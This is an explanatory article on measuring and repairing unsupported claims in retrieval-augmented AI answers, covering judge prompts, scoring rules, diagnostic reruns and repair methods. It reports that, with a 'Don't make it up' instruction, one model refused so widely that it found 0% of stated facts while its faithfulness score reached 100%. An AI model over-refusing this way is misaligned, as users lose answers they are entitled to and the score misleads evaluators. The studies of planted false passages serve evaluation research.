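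This boundary is easier to apply than "benign", though the benchmark's worked example doesn't quite fit it. In the example, an excerpt about the Battle of Gettysburg calls it the war's turning point without naming the war. The answer calls it the turning point of the Civil War, which is marked as supported, and mentions "over 50,000 casualties", which is marked as "not mentioned". Naming the war takes knowledge of a particular event, so a literal reader of the guidelines would reject both additions.

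### Three uses

#### A medical record summary

Suppose a patient's record lists metformin but no diagnosis, and the summary states that the patient has type 2 diabetes. A permissive judge might accept this, because metformin is a very common diabetes drug. But doctors also prescribe it for polycystic ovary syndrome, so the patient may not have diabetes.

Smaller additions cause trouble too. A summary sentence in *Averaging Bias* described PLS, an inherited disorder, as "rare", a word the source never used. The word may be accurate, but a clinician who tries to trace it to the source won't find it there. The strict rule suits this use, as long as someone reviews the rejected claims before deleting them, because some may be valid deductions that a doctor needs, such as a note that the patient lost 4 kg between two recorded weights.

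#### A customer policy answer

Customers usually ask how a policy applies to them, so a useful answer has to draw conclusions. A strict judge might object when the library's assistant tells the father that his 14-year-old can join free. Under the entailment rule, that conclusion counts as adherent, but prices and deadlines drawn from the model's training still do not.

The judge needs to check each deduction carefully. Mohammadi wrote the reference notes to make some false conclusions tempting. One set of notes, about the health surcharge that UK visa applicants pay, explained that family members are entitled to the same health service care as the main visa holder, but didn't explain what the payment buys. "Healthcare is free for all of you" therefore doesn't follow from these notes, although it sounds like a deduction. Some answers made a similar error by turning "most programmes require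 6.5" in an English test into "the score needed is 6.5".

#### A general explanation

When a student asks for an explanation of Gettysburg, the answer can safely mention the American Civil War even if the source article doesn't. An unsupported casualty figure is riskier, because the student may copy it into an essay and cite the article for it. A permissive rule works here if it accepts general background but requires support for figures, dates and facts about particular people.

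The developer should also have told the model that it may add background. If the instructions were to answer only from the article, even a harmless addition violates them.

### Writing the rule for a judge

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) offers a good format. Its judge must rely only on the legal context, not on outside legal knowledge or assumptions about what the law should be. Each label has a short example, and several examples reuse the same sentence about a tenant giving written notice. One example marks "The context does not establish whether the defendant had a license" as fully supported, so the judge shouldn't penalise an answer for admitting that the context lacks information, as RAGAS did in Mohammadi's test.

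This invented prompt sets out the entailment rule in a similar way:

> Accept a claim if the context states it, or if it must be true whenever the context is true. You may use word meanings, grammar and arithmetic. Do not use any other fact, even if you are certain of it. If a claim drops a qualifier or condition from the context, judge the stronger claim that results. If a claim says the context does not cover something, accept it if that is correct. For each claim, name its class and write down any step or outside fact that connects it to the context.

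The borderline examples below use two sentences from a travel policy: "Staff may claim up to 150 euros a night for hotels. Some managers can approve higher rates."

| Class | Borderline claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | Employees can claim as much as 150 euros for a night in a hotel | Accept | Same meaning in other words |
| Implicitly supported | Staff may claim up to 450 euros for three nights | Accept | 3 × 150 = 450 |
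| Implicature only | Some managers cannot approve higher rates | Reject | All of them might be able to |
| Dependent on outside knowledge | The hotel limit is in the currency that France uses | Reject | The policy doesn't mention France |
| Fabricated | The limit includes breakfast | Reject | Nothing in the policy covers meals |
| Contradicting | Staff can never claim more than 150 euros a night | Reject | Some managers can approve more |
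| Ambiguous | Managers can approve higher rates | Report separately | Supported if it means some managers, unsupported if it means managers in general |

The developer would change the verdict on the French currency to switch to the permissive rule. Under the strict rule, the developer would have to decide whether one multiplication is trivial and record that decision in the 450-euro example.

Under Mohammadi's prompt, advice isn't a claim unless it states a fact, and a hedge doesn't cancel a claim. The second half of "I don't know, but it usually depends on your income" therefore still needs support.

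Careful wording doesn't remove all disagreement. Before Mohammadi added these rules, the judge's verdicts matched Mohammadi's own blind labels on 18 of 30 parts of answers. Afterwards they matched on 20 of 30, or 22 with a stronger judge. The samples were small and contained different answers, so they don't show a clear improvement.

Examples may not improve the verdicts either. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* reports that adding three examples the judge had got wrong changed its F1 score from 0.694 to 0.692 on TRIVIA+ and from 0.617 to 0.628 on RAGTruth. The researchers picked those examples at random. Examples chosen to show where each class ends might help more, so a developer should test the prompt with and without them.

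### Reporting two scores

When users or colleagues disagree about the rule, scoring the answers both ways shows how much the disagreement matters. Alpay and Alpay (2026) did this in *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication*, using 900 answers from RAGTruth. People had marked something unsupported in 302 of them (33.6%). Leaving out passages labelled as absent from the context but possibly true reduced this only to 284 (31.6%). One checker let through 13.6% of the unsupported answers under the first definition and 13.0% under the second. These differences are small enough that readers can compare the results without first agreeing on whether outside knowledge counts.

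The rule matters much more in FaithBench, as the results for four of its ten models show. Each summary gets the label of its worst passage.

| Model | Summaries with unwanted content (rank) | Also counting questionable and benign (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% (1st) | 65.6% (joint 2nd) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.3% (2nd) | 62.3% (1st) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% (4th) | 83.6% (joint 7th) |
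| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.5% (5th) | 65.6% (joint 2nd) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks above Gemini 1.5 Flash if only unwanted content counts, but well below it if everything counts. For about 21% of Claude's summaries, the worst problem was a benign addition, a larger share than for any other model. All four models date from 2024 or earlier. The rates are far higher than in ordinary use because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed. With only about 60 summaries per model, one summary changes a rate by roughly 1.5 percentage points.

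Both scores should come from the same judge, because changing the judge can matter as much as changing the rule. Mohammadi had Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 score the same answers by the same written rule. On the parts of questions that the notes covered, Haiku found unsupported additions in 25% of its own answers, while Sonnet found them in 56%. Haiku's ten-point lead over Llama 3.1 8B in overall accuracy also disappeared under Sonnet's scoring. Anyone publishing a score should therefore name the judge and include its prompt.

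## What should be changed once a statement is confirmed unsupported?

Galileo's developer help page *Context vs. Instruction Adherence* advises that "Low adherence means improve context". Improving the context might supply the library's missing Saturday hours, but it wouldn't correct the claim that visitors can book study rooms online, which the context already ruled out. The right fix depends on the cause, which a developer can often find by rerunning the question with one thing changed.

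### Repeat the original run first

A model can give different answers to the same input, so a claim may disappear after a change that had no effect on it. Suppose the Saturday claim appears in 30% of runs. A single run without it means little, because that would happen 70% of the time without any change. Ten such runs in a row would happen by chance only about 3% of the time (0.7^10). The developer should therefore run the original input 10 or 20 times, count how often the claim appears in any wording, and do the same after each change.

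Setting the temperature to 0, which makes the model pick the most likely word each time, doesn't solve the problem. In early tests at that setting, Mohammadi found a case that got the same verdict in nine out of ten runs. Six days later, all three new runs gave the opposite verdict. The original and changed inputs should therefore be run on the same day, ideally alternating between them.

### Is the evidence in the document store?

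The developer searches the whole document store by hand for the missing evidence, trying several wordings. For the Saturday hours, the search terms might include "weekend" and "opening times" as well as "Saturday". If a timetable turns up, retrieval failed to return it. Otherwise, better retrieval probably can't help, and either someone has to add the information or the assistant has to say that it isn't available. An empty search isn't conclusive, since the timetable could be a scanned image or use words nobody tried.

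Even when the passage exists, the fault may lie in the agent's queries rather than the search program. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, studied agents that write their own search queries. In one example, the question is who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. The publisher was Frederick Douglass, but an agent may settle on William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper, and use its remaining searches on Nell's marriage even though passages about Douglass were available.

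Wei and colleagues compared an existing agent with one that kept a checklist of unanswered sub-questions, using the same search program and documents for both. On 1,000 questions, the existing agent gave 382 wrong answers that lacked a required passage, and the checklist agent gave 234. The search program must have been able to find any passage that the checklist helped to recover. It might also be able to find a passage that stays missing, because the agent may not have tried the right query.

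The extra evidence improved the answers less than expected. Accuracy was 44.9% for the first agent and 50.2% for the second. The second agent more often gave up or reasoned badly from the evidence it had found, although the checklist also made some reasoning errors easier to identify. Finding a missing passage therefore doesn't show that its absence caused the unsupported claim.

### Does the claim persist with the right passage in place?

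To test that, the developer replaces an irrelevant passage with the right one and runs the question again. The two passages should be similar in length, so that little else changes. If the claim disappears, the missing passage was probably the cause. If it persists, the model may have ignored or misread the passage, or another passage may conflict with it. The false claim about online booking doesn't need this test, because the correct sentence was already in the context.

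The test works only if the inserted passage is enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if the question has a plausible answer given the information in it, so the definition can be applied without knowing the right answer. In one example, the question is which country Ali lives in. A context that mentions only that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient, because it could be Paris, Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

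Context can be sufficient for a question even when the answer doesn't fully adhere to it, because adherence depends on the claims in the answer. For example, the library page is sufficient for the question "When does the library close on weekdays?", but an answer that adds Saturday hours still contains an unsupported claim.

Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label contexts as sufficient or insufficient, and its labels matched their own on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They then tested several 2024 models. Some answers were wrong even when the context was sufficient, so better retrieval alone would not have fixed them. When the context was insufficient, the leading models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly, mostly from training knowledge but sometimes by guessing. A developer who measures only correctness would count these answers as successes, though many would fail a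 context adherence check.

Adding passages also made the models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without context and 52% with it. Some of that drop is welcome, because the passages often contained the answer. But when the passages didn't contain it, models tended to give a wrong answer more often than they declined.

A passage that nearly answers the question can encourage guessing. Suppose someone asks which disease lovastatin treats. The expected answer is familial hyperlipidemia, but the passage names only the broader group, hyperlipidemia. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, tested such passages with 130 questions about drugs. They took passages that named the exact disease and either replaced its name with that of the broader group or deleted every sentence that mentioned it. Three small models declined to answer 17.4 percentage points less often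 with the broader name than with the sentences deleted, and they gave wrong answers 5.1 points more often. The questions and the rest of each passage stayed the same, so the broader name caused the difference.

Developers can also plant an error. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) describes doing this with agents that retrieve information in several steps. According to the paper, a correct final answer is evidence that the agent didn't carry the error through to its output.

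### Does the claim return without the context?

Removing the documents tests whether a claim came from training. If the assistant still places Harlow library in Essex without them, it probably learned where Harlow is during training. The test is weaker for claims that are easy to guess. Many libraries close at 6 pm, so the assistant could give that closing time again without having learned anything about this library. A claim that doesn't return may still have come from training, if something in the documents was needed to prompt it.

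An empty context also changes the form of the prompt and may make the model refuse to answer. *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) instead replaces the retrieved documents with random ones and measures how much the model's next-word predictions change. A large change suggests that the model relied heavily on the original documents. A developer without access to those predictions can swap in unrelated documents and count how often the model repeats the claim.

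Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, made similar comparisons on a large scale. They divided 4,500 questions into about 35,000 smaller ones. Three models answered each one from the passages alone, from the passages plus their own knowledge, and without passages. Elchafei and colleagues concluded that models had overridden the evidence in 28.4% of the medical questions and 42.3% of the general ones, while retrieval had failed in only 7.0% and 5.8%.

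Those figures probably exaggerate how often models ignore evidence. One of the questions labelled "overridden" was whether Billy Vessels won the Heisman Trophy, an American football award. The retrieved passages were on the right topic, but the model declined to answer when it had to rely on them alone, and the researchers noted that the evidence was insufficient. Declining was therefore correct, and the problem was retrieval. Someone should check that a passage contains the answer before concluding that the model ignored it.

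### Does the instruction invite the claim?

Mohammadi's basic prompt told models only that they were advisory assistants and that reference material followed. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts of questions that the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Mohammadi then added one sentence telling them to answer only from the material and to point out what it didn't cover. The rates fell to 0% and 6%, so both models had been able to stay within the material but hadn't been told to.

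A stricter instruction can suppress an unsupported claim whatever its source, so the claim's disappearance doesn't rule out that it came from training. Removing one suspect phrase from the prompt, such as "give a full and helpful answer", and leaving the rest unchanged is more informative. If the claim then appears less often over repeated runs, the phrase probably contributed to it.

### Matching the repair to the cause

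| Result of the tests | Likely cause | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| The document store has no evidence on the point | A gap in the documents | Add the information, or let the model say the context is silent |
| The evidence exists, and inserting it removes the claim | Retrieval | Improve the search program or the queries |
| The claim persists with the evidence in place | The model ignored or misread it | Ask for a citation for each statement, or correct the claim afterwards |
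| The claim returns without the documents | Knowledge from training | Tell the model to leave out or mark outside facts, or use decoding that favours the context |
| The claim becomes rarer when a phrase is removed from the prompt | The instruction | Keep the revised prompt |

Several causes can act together, so the developer should make one repair at a time and repeat the runs.

#### Better retrieval

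*Faithful by Design* (2026) describes adding retrieval to a system that summarises clinical trials. An automatic faithfulness score rose by 0.013, a small gain but unlikely to be due to chance. However, none of the automatic scores correlated meaningfully with the ratings for unsupported claims. One had a correlation of −0.058, where 0 means no relationship. So the higher score doesn't show that the summaries contained fewer unsupported claims. To judge a change in retrieval, a developer should count confirmed errors before and after.

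#### Citations and marked inferences

A developer can ask the model to cite a passage for each statement and mark anything it inferred, such as the part in parentheses in "The café shuts at 5 pm (an hour before the library)". This makes the statements quicker to check, though it may not prevent errors.

Whether a statement cites a relevant passage also gives some indication of whether it is factual. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) reports an expert evaluation in which 94.0% of Llama 3.1 8B's statements that cited a relevant passage were factual, compared with 85.3% of those that cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. This doesn't show that asking for citations makes answers more accurate, since statements that are easy to get right may also be easier to cite.

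#### Permission to say the context is silent

Mohammadi's extra sentence almost eliminated invented answers to uncovered questions, but with it, Llama 3.1 8B also failed to answer 7% of the parts that the material did cover. In most of the remaining errors, the answer made a claim stronger, for example by turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "no". Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the answers and found added claims in 17% of Haiku's covered parts and 19% of Llama's.

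Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small models permission to decline questions. When the passages contained the answer, this permission reduced the share of questions the models answered from 91.7% to 79.3%. Of the answers they no longer gave, 45.8% had been correct.

Setiawan also planted false answers, for example by replacing the singer Tami Lynn's name with Anne Archer's. The models answered 58.2% of these questions when they were not allowed to decline. When they were allowed to, they still answered 41.6%, usually with the planted name. Such an answer is false but adheres fully to the context, so an adherence check will not catch it, and someone has to correct the document itself.

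More specific instructions can also have side effects. Rayeed and colleagues told models to decline when a passage named only a broad category. The models declined 15.2 points more often on those passages, but also 9.1 points more often on passages that named the exact answer, which lowered the rate of correct answers by 6.3 points.

Joren and colleagues instead used a separate model to decide when to withhold an answer, based on whether the context was sufficient and how confident the answering model was. This method raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10% among the questions the system answered. It also lets a developer choose how often the system may decline to answer.

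#### Decoding that favours the context

At each step, a model gives every possible next word a score and chooses among the likeliest. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, add a bonus to the score of every word that appears in the source. In one version, the size of the bonus depends on how much the context affects the model's predictions:

bonus = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × D

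D is 0 if the model predicts the same next words with and without the context, and approaches 1 as the predictions diverge.

On a set of news summaries, this version gave Llama 3 8B a factual consistency score of 66.9, against 51.9 for the best of three earlier decoding methods. But on questions where the context contradicted what the model had learned, Llama 2 13B was right 26.0% of the time with this version, compared with 74.2% with an earlier method called ADACAD.

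These are older open models, and the method requires access to the scores, which many commercial services don't provide. The method also favors individual words without checking the claims they form, so it could make a false claim more likely if that claim uses the page's own words, as the one about online booking does.

#### Deleting or replacing the claim

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared three automated ways of correcting RAGTruth answers after a model had written them: deleting each unsupported claim, replacing it with text from the source, or rewriting it. Three models evaluated the 916 repaired answers, and by all three evaluations, deletion removed unsupported content from the largest share. But deletion kept only 64.3% of the text, while rewriting, the least effective method, kept 80.1%.

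The library's Saturday closing time should be deleted, because the page has nothing to replace it with. The claim about online booking should be replaced, since the father should know that visitors can't book online.

The software also edited 83.5% of the answers that annotators had marked as clean. Some of those edits may have been justified, because RAGTruth's annotators missed many errors. But at that rate, automatically repairing every answer is likely to damage many sound ones.

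### Why completeness must be measured too

A developer could give the library answer a perfect claim ratio by deleting everything except the year the library opened. Splunk, a software company, therefore pairs context adherence with completeness, which measures how much of the relevant information in the context an answer includes. Suppose a reviewer lists five facts on the library page that the father needs. The answer "Your son can join free" would score 1.0 for context adherence but 0.2 for completeness, because it includes only one of the five.

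In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) show how an instruction can raise one score while lowering the other. They inserted invented facts into text from Balzac's novels and asked models about stated facts, conclusions that followed from the text, and things it didn't mention. One version of the prompt told the models to answer "Not mentioned" when the text had no information, and added "Don't make it up". In this study, faithfulness means not inventing an answer when the information is missing.

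| Model | Faithfulness, without → with the instruction | Stated facts found, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 74.1% → 89.8% | 96.4% → 90.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86.7% → 91.2% | 99.4% → 98.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.5% → 87.0% | 98.4% → 98.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% → 82.4% | 78.7% → 78.8% |

DeepSeek became more faithful with little downside, while Gemini and Claude barely changed. ChatGPT-5-mini improved the most but found fewer of the stated facts. With the longest text it could accept, the share it found fell from 89% to 72%.

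Ebrahimzadeh and Salili point out that a model could score 100% for faithfulness by refusing every question. ChatGPT-5-mini came close to this when the facts were clustered around the middle of the longest text. With the instruction, its faithfulness rose from 80% to 100%, while the share of stated facts it found fell from 60% to 0%. (Each of these scores rests on about ten questions.)

However, refusal explains only part of the average gain. Refusing a random 6% of all questions would account for ChatGPT-5-mini's whole drop in stated facts found, but would have raised faithfulness by less than 2 points. Faithfulness rose by almost 16 points, so the model probably also got better at recognising when information was missing. By the same calculation, refusal accounts for about 5 of the 17 points gained with the longest text.

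Shorter answers can raise a score too, because they contain fewer claims that might fail. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compares prompts for concise, neutral and verbose answers, with 50 answers each. The concise answers scored highest on RAGAS's claim ratio. After a statistical adjustment for length, the order reversed, and verbose answers scored 0.824, neutral ones 0.791 and concise ones 0.714.

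Retrieval can also make answers less complete. The medical evaluation counted how many of the statements experts considered essential appeared in each answer. When retrieval missed the evidence for such statements, Llama 3.1 8B included 39.4% of them, compared with 46.7% when it answered without retrieval. GPT-4o's share fell from 63.2% to 58.8% for statements whose evidence the system had retrieved but the answer didn't cite. Unlike Splunk's measure, this one counts essential facts even if the context lacks them. A team that measures only what the context contains would miss the harm from poor retrieval.

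### When the diagnosis was a false alarm

If the context supports the claim under the chosen rule, the answer should stay as it is, and the checker or the rule should be fixed instead. For example, *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compares a standard retrieval system with one that answers from a wiki written by a language model. At first, a scoring model judged 18.9% of the retrieval system's cited claims as supported, against 40.2% of the wiki's. But the scorer had been given cut-off passages for 128 of the retrieval system's 132 cited claims and for none of the wiki's. With the full passages, 57 of the 132 verdicts changed, and the retrieval system scored higher than the wiki on supported claims. A developer acting on the first result might have replaced the better-supported system.

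The repair depends on why the checker raised the false alarm. If it saw only part of the context, it needs the full text. If it rejected the café's 5 pm closing time because it missed the subtraction, it may need an example in its prompt or a stronger model. If it followed instructions that exclude deductions the application should allow, the developer should rewrite those instructions. After any of these changes, the developer should rerun the checker on confirmed errors as well as the false alarms.
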